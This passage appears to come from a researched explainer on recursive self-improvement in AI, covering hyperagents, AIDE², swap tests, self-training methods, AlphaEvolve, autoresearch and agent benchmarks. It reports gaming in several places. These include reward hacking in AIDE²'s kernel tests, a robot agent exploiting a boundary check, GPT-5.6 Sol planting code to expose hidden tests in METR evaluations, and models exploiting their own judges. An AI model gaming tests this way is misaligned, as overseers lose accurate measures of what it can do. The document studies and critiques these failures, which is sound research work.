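| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM as published | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The robot test shows some transfer. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward, but the final test required rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Simply rewarding height makes the robot stand tall, but the hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump.

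The starting agent scored 0 on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. A coin toss would be right half the time, which also makes the gain less impressive. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task. In a harder test, the system improved a mathematics grader that experts had designed, raising its accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%.

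A run of 100 rounds used about 83.6 million tokens, of which 33 million went to writing the edits and the rest to testing them. The agents ran in sandboxes with no general internet access and never saw the final tests.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the evaluator or the rule for choosing which agent to edit. This keeps results comparable, but University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The Cambridge team and its collaborators let the evaluators change along with the agents and check each new evaluator against a fixed reference. This creates a different problem, because the system's graders then help to score its own agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that without the system's own grader on the panel, its proof-writing agent scores 4.03, compared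 with 4.08 for one designed by people.

### AIDE² and the research agent

The company Weco AI applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco first reported on the system, AIDE², on 14 July 2026 and called it the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues followed in September with a paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

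AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. It tries different solutions until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then submits one. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent sees only a public score, while the outer loop grades each rewrite on hidden data and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't win by spending more.

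In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs kept two and four. These counts are weak evidence of improvement, because some rewrites would pass by luck even if none of them helped. If scores differed only by independent noise, the second version tested would have a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. Over 99 rewrites, the expected number of accepted changes is

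1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Chen, Zhu and Zheng derive this figure as a benchmark for any loop that keeps the highest score. Real noise isn't fully independent, so the comparison with AIDE² is rough.

Tests on tasks not used in the selection are much stronger evidence. The table compares the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years.

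| Agent | Contest optimisation problems | Machine learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Machine learning research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four tests. The final version clearly beat the production agent on the contest problems and the weather task, although the weather result comes from only three runs of a single task. On research code the two were practically equal. Spending was limited to $5 per run for the first two columns and $15 for weather, so testing one agent on all three would cost at most $875. Srikanth and colleagues do not give a total cost for the eight-day run, but they describe further repeats as prohibitively expensive.

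Most of the useful rewrites changed how the agent uses its budget. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and included its full history in its prompts. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and, every five steps, continues the best solution under a different strategy. It also summarises its history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Other additions may do nothing, such as a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, which never changed the agent's choice of solution in the held-out runs.

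A better harness can matter as much as a better model. In a separate comparison on the contest problems with a $20 limit, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. But on the machine learning competitions, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

### Score gaming in AIDE²

Hidden grading kept the loop from accepting many rewrites with misleading gains. About a quarter of the working rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best on the public score.

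Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents for reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving its purpose. Agents wrote faster versions of small routines that run on AI chips, and the researchers then used those routines in real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the routine was faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup during training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final version, compared with 39% for the production agent. With 38 cases, the difference between the final version and the production agent is about three cases. The definition also includes honest mistakes, so the fall may be due to more careful engineering rather than less gaming. According to iCompaas, the July report gave a fall from 63% to 34%, compared with 42% for the production agent.

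One accepted change is harder to classify. A scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation although it could have exploited the flaw. The repair seems reasonable, but it shows that the agent's code could affect the hidden grading, so a less benign patch might have raised the grade in the same way.

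### What Weco claims

The September paper claims that AIDE² improved its own research efficiency and that the gains carried over to new tasks. However, Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the rewrites in the eight-day run and did not change. The agent that improved was a simpler, related one running on Gemini 3 Flash. The result does not meet the definition of an improver gain, because a fixed improver produced a better product.

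According to iCompaas's summary, the July report claimed that the system improved itself more efficiently than people had improved it by hand. The system took eight days and people took two years, but those two years of work produced the agent that wrote the rewrites. The comparison therefore shows what the agent could add in eight days, not how long it would have taken to reach the same result without that agent.

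Weco does not claim to have achieved what it calls ignition, where the improved agent is also better at running the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues consider ignition necessary for self-improvement to turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones.

### The swap test

Suppose an agent scores 20 on a test. It spends a week editing its own code and reaches 30. The revised agent spends another week editing with the same budget and reaches 45. The first week added 10 points and the second added 15, which looks like acceleration.

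The revised agent may be a better improver, but it also started from a different system. The first week's work may have included a repair that let the agent run its own tests, after which any improver could have made quick progress. Researchers can check this with a swap test, in which they give the revised improver a copy of the original system, which scored 20, and the same budget the original improver had.

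| | Starting from the system at 20 | Starting from the system at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | Reaches 30 | Not tried |
| Revised improver | Swap test | Reaches 45 |

If the revised improver also reaches only 30, the experiment has not shown that the revision made the improver better, and the larger second step probably came from the better starting point. If it reaches 36, it is six points better than the original from that start. The researchers could also run the original improver on the system at 30. If it reaches only 38, the revised improver is better at that later stage, even if it has no advantage at the beginning.

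In general, let g(s, I) be the average gain on held-out tasks when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. There is an improver gain at s if

g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

An ordinary run measures the original improver only on the original system and the revised improver only on the revised system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that no number of runs can isolate the improver's effect if each system always appears with the same improver. Gains may also shrink as scores approach the top of a benchmark, even while the improver gets better.

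The two improvers must start from identical systems, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. Two agents can both score zero, one because it can't solve the problems and the other because it puts correct answers in the wrong format. Almost any improver will do better with the second. Researchers also need to run each improver several times, because one good result may be luck.

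Many papers instead compare a run that can revise its improver with one that keeps the original throughout, as in the hyperagents experiment with a frozen meta agent. This comparison shows whether allowing revisions helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon contain different systems, so it doesn't show that the later improver would do better than the original if both started from the same system.

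In the swap test of AIDE², which Weco calls the ignition test, the step-47 agent and the production agent each ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, always starting with the step-47 agent's code. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. It does suggest that an agent can be better at research tasks without being better at improving agents, since the step-47 agent had outscored the production agent on the contest and weather tests.

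The evidence for hyperagents is stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested meta agents that had developed during work on paper decisions and robots by having them improve an agent for grading Olympiad mathematics. For comparison, the original meta agents were given the same starting agent and the same 50 rounds. No meta agent could change during the test. The median gain was 0.62 with the later meta agents and 0.00 with the originals. Transferring only the old task agents gave a gain of 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the meta agents. The later meta agents had added records of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

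This is a real gain in the improver, but its size depends on an unusual starting point. The first grading agent scored zero because its answers were again in the wrong format, and the original meta agents may have failed mainly because they never fixed this. A test that started from a working grader would better measure later progress. The two sides also had the same number of rounds but may have used different numbers of tokens.

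The advantage largely disappeared in a longer experiment in which the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems that started with the transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier work seems to have given only a temporary advantage. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

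### How often researchers test the improver

In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng published a census of how researchers support claims of recursive self-improvement. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with that phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 presented and evaluated a working improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

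The label covers very different things, even among the 90. In 52, the loop changed part of the system that ran it. In 25, it changed a component that the system used afterwards, and in 13 it improved something separate from the system. Four made only corrections specific to the task at hand.

| What the studies reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 | 90% |
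| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| A comparison with another method at the same budget | 33 of 90 | 37% |
| Independent evaluation of two or more runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| Evaluation across rounds, among studies claiming that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| A swap test at the same budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 | 15% |

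The gap between the first two rows matters because in many studies, including SICA's, the researchers tested their systems on tasks they had also used to choose those systems. In others, they held out only part of their results or did not explain how they kept selection and testing separate. In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers ran the loop only once or did not say how often they ran it, so readers can't tell whether the method is reliable or one run was lucky.

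Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new method came out ahead in 22 of those. But only four of the 23 met the full standard, including STOP, which had a mixed result, and *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Of the rest, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets matched, and nine made some other comparison.

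The census also shows why a rising score is not enough. In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results showed that gains made during development carried over only partly or not at all to an independent test. One robot system went through 123 rounds and accepted changes that had passed its checks, yet never completed its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the program counted as reaching an object. In another study, one version of a harness had the highest development score, 92.8, but scored within a point of the original harness on unfamiliar tasks.

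Fourteen of the 90 systems changed their own evaluator, and eight of those had no fixed outside reference to keep the new evaluator honest.

The census omits papers that study the same mechanisms without using the phrase, and 106 of its 173 papers appeared on or after 1 September 2026. It also records only what papers report, so a missing test does not mean that the researchers never ran one or that the system would have failed it. The 15% share is based on only 26 claims of a better improver, so its 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 34%. As a partial check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 20 well-known works, nearly all from outside their search. Eight of these claimed a better improver, and only STOP had a swap test.

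The coding of the papers was also imperfect. An AI assistant coded the papers first, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements, agreeing with the person on 174. Among the studies in that sample presented as recursive self-improvement, only 45% evaluated on tasks unused for selection and 14% independently evaluated repeated runs, so the headline figures of 60% and 22% are probably too high. The count of four is more reliable because an independent human coder checked all the improver comparisons.

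The census does not count hyperagents as having a swap test because the transfer experiment it covered moved the task agent and the meta agent together. The search closed on 17 October 2026, and the experiment that moves the meta agent alone appears in a revision of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November.

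## Changing how a model is trained

SICA, the hyperagents and AIDE² all rewrote software around models whose weights stayed the same. A developer that wants a more capable model has to change the weights, and to keep getting more capable models, it has to improve the process that produces them. Much of that work is ordinary programming, but an agent that can trace a crash in a training job is not necessarily close to being able to improve the training method, because the two tasks are less alike than they look.

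### Debugging and training improvement compared

| | Repairing a program | Improving a training process |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Code that fails to do what its owner intended | Data, objectives, algorithms or code that may already work as intended |
| Time and cost of one trial | Often minutes and a few cents | Five minutes for a tiny model, two hours and $48 for a small one, weeks or months for a leading one |
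| Signal | A test passes or fails | A score that varies from run to run |
| From small scale to large | A correct fix usually stays correct | A setting that suits a small model may not suit a large one |
| Who benefits | The program's owner and users | Everyone who uses the finished model, and the developer if later models use the same process |

The figures for small models come from *nanochat*, an open codebase by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a language model from scratch. Its benchmark is the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a combined score from 22 tests. Training GPT-2 originally took a week and cost about $43,000.

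Even at this scale, test scores are noisy. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven runs of identical code, whose scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven missed the target of 0.2565. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 55 runs of each of two versions to detect a true difference of 0.002 between their average scores, using a threshold of two standard errors. At $48 a run, that comparison would cost more than $5,000. Researchers therefore often rely on a less noisy measure, how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and hope that test scores improve with it.

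Results from small models also may not hold for larger ones. Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights, on a model with 12 layers. A model with 26 layers worked better with twice that batch size. Developers of leading models face the same problem over a much larger range of sizes, and they can't afford to test every idea with a full training run.

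Some changes are both repairs and improvements. An agent system called Station took part in a public contest to train a small model quickly. According to METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, Station discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a fault that people had missed for months. Nothing had crashed, so only someone looking for a faster or better run was likely to notice it.

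An AI system can contribute to how a model is trained by producing the data or rewards the model learns from, or by editing the training code. The agent that proposes a change gains nothing at first, whoever makes it, because its weights are already fixed. The benefit comes only when a developer trains the agent's successor with the new process.

### Learning from worked answers

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model generate its own training material. The researchers started with thousands of questions and correct answers, but only a handful of examples that showed the reasoning. The model wrote out reasoning and an answer for each question. Software kept the attempts that reached the correct answer and trained the original model on them. The newly trained model wrote the next batch, and the process repeated until scores stopped rising.

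A model trained this way learns nothing from questions it can't answer, so the researchers added hints. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model got it wrong, they gave it the answer, "grocery cart," and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed, as if it had found the answer unaided.

The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion weights. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 percentage points above GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On addition, its accuracy on two-digit sums started below 1%, and after 16 rounds it reached 89.5% accuracy over sums of one to five digits.

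STaR comes close to a swap test. Every round trains the same original model, so the main difference between rounds is which version wrote the training data. If round five produces a better model than round four, the later version's data has worked better from the same starting weights. However, the training budgets differ, because the number of training steps normally rose by 20% each round, so round 16 had about 15 times as many as round one. The gains also stopped, so they did not compound for long.

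Another weakness of the answer key is that it checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 60% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess correctly on another 8% of the questions, so about one in eight of the attempts that pass the filter contains reasoning that didn't lead to the answer. The model then learns to imitate that reasoning too.

### Models that grade themselves

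Many tasks have no answer key. The usual way to grade answers to them was with a separate scoring model trained on people's preferences, which stayed fixed while the main model improved. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a judge that could improve too, so in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* they used the model itself. It wrote several answers to a request and graded them, and training made the better-graded answers more likely.

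"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes a version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, that graded its own answers and was then trained on those grades. After three rounds, it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. It also became better at grading, which made this one of the first training loops in which a model improved part of the process used to train it.

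*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, where a fluent answer may still contain a wrong step. If the judge stops improving, its grades stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones, and the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, which trains the judge as well to prevent this, using a third role that grades the judge's grades. It also corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. The same model plays all three roles, so an error it cannot recognise may pass through all of them.

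### Self-play without human tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes its own programming puzzles and learns by solving them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the model has to supply whichever is missing. If the program squares a number and adds one, the model may have to work out the output for an input of 3, which is 10, or find an input that gives 10. In a third kind of puzzle, it gets several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

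Software runs each proposed program before it becomes a puzzle and rejects any that contain errors, do something unsafe or give different results on different runs. Running the programs also produces the correct answers, so no person has to write them. "Zero data" refers only to this stage, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text during pretraining.

A self-play system also needs puzzles of suitable difficulty, because a model has little to learn from if it solves every puzzle or none. R-Zero, a related method, trains a challenger to set problems at the edge of what a solver can do, with both starting from the same model. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues describe how such systems can fail when challengers settle on a narrow range of problems because those problems earn reward, leaving the solver with nothing new to learn.

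### SEAL and the fixed update rule

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model more control over its own training. In their method, SEAL, the model receives new information or a few examples of a task and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and may include settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. For example, it could turn a passage about a bridge into a list of questions and answers. Software trains the model on the self-edit and then tests the updated version. The test score is the reward, so the model learns to write self-edits that improve its performance.

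SEAL changes part of the improver because it trains a model to produce material, called a self-edit, that improves a model. A swap test would have an early and a late version of SEAL each write training data for identical copies of one model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but SEAL lets the model control only the data and settings that a fixed procedure turns into new weights.

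| Method | What the model produces | What scores or selects it | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Written reasoning | An answer key | Questions, answers and a few worked examples |
| Self-rewarding models | Answers and grades | The model itself | The starting model and the grading instructions |
| Absolute Zero | Puzzles and solutions | Running the code | The kinds of puzzle and the rules for a valid one |
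| SEAL | Training data and settings | The updated model's test score | The tasks and the form a self-edit takes |

As in chess self-play, people wrote the training algorithm in all four cases, and no step in the loop generates an alternative. A model can therefore improve for many rounds while its training method stays the same. Chen and colleagues describe a version of this problem in industry, where repeated training campaigns preserved a model's new behaviours but produced no knowledge about how to run the next campaign.

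A fixed training algorithm also limits what better data can achieve. Chen and colleagues cite research on procedures that a model can carry out step by step but can't learn from written examples of those steps. More rounds of the same training would not remove such a limit. Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities or mainly makes a model use abilities it already had.

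### Why gains follow the evaluator

A training loop can improve a model only in ways that its evaluator can detect. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by running code, trained judges and a model's own confidence, which is the easiest signal to obtain and to game. Demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order, which they call a pattern they observed in the literature, not a measured law. The ranking explains why Absolute Zero sets programming puzzles instead of history questions. The model can invent any number of puzzles because running a program settles the answer.

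One experiment in the survey tested self-assessment by having models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were mostly rewording what they already had. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

Training can be unstable even when the evaluator is reliable. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin in which a model learned to write code with a simple pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was sound, so the problem was how the algorithm adjusted the weights. An agent that could improve only the data or the tests could not fix this.

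### Self-confirming errors and model collapse

If the same model produces answers and judges them, its mistakes can reinforce one another. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the model's reward for an answer is

r(y) = log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability the model already gives to answer y. The model therefore learns to prefer whatever it already considered likely.

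Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with 60% probability and the right one with 40%, and each round of training squares the ratio of the two probabilities. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the right answer had started at 60%, its probability would have risen to 96% instead. This kind of self-reward can raise scores when a model's most likely answers are usually right, but it also makes the model more confident in its remaining errors. A check based on the model's confidence would then be worst at catching those errors.

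Model collapse is a different failure, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer content that those models could produce. Suppose a word appears once in every thousand sentences. If a model reproduces this rate perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences would not learn the word and could not pass it on. Shumailov and colleagues showed this kind of loss in a paper in *Nature*.

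Collapse depends on how developers use the generated data. Keeping the original data, filtering new material and adding fresh observations can all prevent it. But Zenil and colleagues note that a model can avoid collapse without improving. A successor that copies its predecessor perfectly is no better than it, so improvement requires selecting changes by a standard other than similarity to the old model.

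They also analyse how much outside information a loop needs, using a simple model in which each generation mixes some outside data with its own output. If the outside share in generation *s* is αₛ, the fraction of the original error left after *t* generations is

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

With a constant share of 10%, less than a tenth of the error remains after 22 generations. The share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. If it falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the error remains after 99 generations. If it falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size. Whether the error disappears depends on the total correction over time, not on a fixed minimum in every generation. Real training also introduces new errors. Chen and colleagues report that nobody has established how little outside information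 is enough in practice.

These results weaken both the claim that self-training must end in collapse and the idea that a model could become steadily more capable in isolation just by producing more text. A training loop that runs programs or experiments can use their results to correct the model without human involvement.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

An agent can also edit training code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that did this for Gemini, the model family that the agent runs on. A person gives AlphaEvolve a goal, a starting program and an evaluator. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better-considered changes. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts.

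One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a small routine that runs on AI chips) that multiplies large tables of numbers by splitting the job into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the job, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If it takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the share of total time saved is

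f(1 − 1/s)

With a kernel speedup of *s* = 1.23 and a 1% saving in training time, the kernel's original share of training time, *f*, comes to about 5%. In a training run that used to take 100 hours, the kernel took about 5.3 hours and now takes about 4.3. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving is still worth having when one training run can cost tens of millions of dollars in chip time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, mostly through many small changes. Matching one year's reduction would take about 110 separate savings of 1%, so one such kernel is a modest contribution to progress that was already fast.

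AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models it depends on, and Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. As with the profiler, though, finishing Gemini's training 1% sooner does not make Gemini better at finding the next saving. Google could use the saved time to train a stronger model, but nobody has measured how much that would help AlphaEvolve's next search.

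People also chose what to speed up. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, researcher Alexander Novikov said the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut the work on a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Other problems need more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 project to speed up computation on encrypted data, a programmer still began by writing the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator.

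### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy reported on autoresearch, a system that could change much of the training process, including the model's design and how it learns. This goes further than making a kernel faster, which can be done without changing what a model learns. An agent edits a single file of training code, trains a small model for a fixed time and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. Then it tries another edit.

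Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments on a 12-layer nanochat model in two days and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%.

Some of the 20 changes may have been accepted by luck. By the calculation used earlier for AIDE², a loop that keeps only the highest score so far would accept about six changes in 700 trials even if none of them helped. The larger model gives better evidence that the changes helped, because five runs with the new code averaged 0.269 on the combined test score and seven runs with the old code averaged 0.257, even though the new runs were shorter. nanochat's *Leaderboard* adds that training could probably have been shortened slightly further.

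About three quarters of the saving came from training on less text, which the changes made possible. Karpathy decided how far to reduce it.

Some of the agent's work was close to debugging. In *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, Schmid describes how it found a multiplier missing from one of the model's calculations. Karpathy had overlooked the error in code he had already tuned carefully.

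The previous record on nanochat's leaderboard came from switching to a different public dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. That 27% reduction was more than twice as large as the one from the agent's 20 changes combined. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success, and someone else discovered the one that worked. The agent could not have found this improvement because the setup did not allow it to change the data.

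Critics said that autoresearch mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good settings and model designs. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker because his agent can write any code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet. An agent can try changes that nobody listed in advance, but many useful changes may be adjustments that AutoML would also have found.

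Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Station competed, suggest that modest changes can greatly speed up training. METR examined all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time for a small model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31 times. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate produced a speedup of about 21 times, and deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5.

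AI agents shared credit with people for four of the records. METR rated none of the four as deep, but found them similar to recent human contributions. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded these records or how closely people directed the agents. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the same contest about 10,000 times. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

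The depth of an innovation may matter more when it has to carry over to large models. Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights, was one of the rare breakthroughs in the speedrun. People invented it early in the contest, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both leading Chinese models. METR cites research that found the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow. A trick that works only on small models could win the contest but be useless to a company such as Google, which trains much larger ones.

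The Autoresearch agent adjusted a much smaller and weaker model than the one it ran on, as Kahn points out, so it did not improve itself. Karpathy supplied the codebase, the instructions, the measure of success and the time limit, and decided which model to test the results on. He expects every leading company to use the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones, but concedes that this is much more complex at scale. A leading company's training code is orders of magnitude longer than the 630 lines his agent had to understand.

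### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task before release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

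Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as the speedup to expect in real training. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A large speedup may be easy if that code is very inefficient, but specialists have already spent years improving the code for leading models. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code.

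That makes the test similar to one half of a swap test. Mythos Preview achieved much more than Opus 4 from the same starting point, which would be an improver gain if both also had the same budget, but Anthropic's essay does not give the budgets. The test also measures only one kind of improvement. People chose the goal and the correctness checks, and a faster program that passes the checks is clearly better. Claude therefore did not have to decide whether a slightly higher score was real or whether a new idea would work on a larger model.

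The speed test also doesn't show how much earlier versions of Claude contributed to Mythos Preview's skill, because Anthropic's staff, more computation and better data contributed too. Nor does it show whether any of Claude's speedups were used in the code that trained its successor. AlphaEvolve's 1% is much smaller than a speedup of 52 times, but it applies to the training of a leading model, which neither autoresearch nor Anthropic's test tried to measure.

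## Whether AI can conduct AI research unaided

In autoresearch and Anthropic's speed test, people chose the goal and how to score progress toward it before the agent began. An AI system that built its own successor would also have to decide what was worth investigating and when a result was sound enough to build on.

A research project has roughly five steps: choosing a question, designing experiments, running them, interpreting the results and reporting them. Suppose a company's models make mistakes when adding long lists of numbers. A researcher has to decide whether the problem deserves a month's work, then design a revealing test, such as training two small models on different kinds of worked sums. Someone has to get the code running on the company's chips. If one model scores two points higher, the researcher must judge whether the difference is real and decide what to try next. The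 researcher must then write an account that colleagues can rely on. Epoch AI uses a finer breakdown, which splits a leading company's research work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Most studies give AI only some of the five steps and leave the rest to people.

### Running experiments

Current agents are good at reproducing a published paper's results when given its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

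Agents can also build experiments from scratch. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions and six days for each. The agents debugged rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the harness. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

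METR's time horizon is a common measure of how much an agent can do alone. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon means a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person 12 hours, however long the agent takes. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

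METR is running out of tasks long enough for the newest models. It could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its current tasks can measure. Cheating has also made some results hard to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. In some cases, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about a task's hidden tests. The estimate of the model's horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

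According to METR's *Notes*, when code changes by recent agents pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers would still reject roughly half of them. A longer time horizon on tasks with a clear goal is also weak evidence of how an agent would handle a vague question over a month.

### Designing experiments towards a known score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

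(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's test score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's score after training with the new method. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the new method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between w and c.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared code and findings in a forum. Some of their methods were simple, but others seemed "alien" to the researchers. One of these kept only the training examples whose labels matched the strong model's internal representation of the data.

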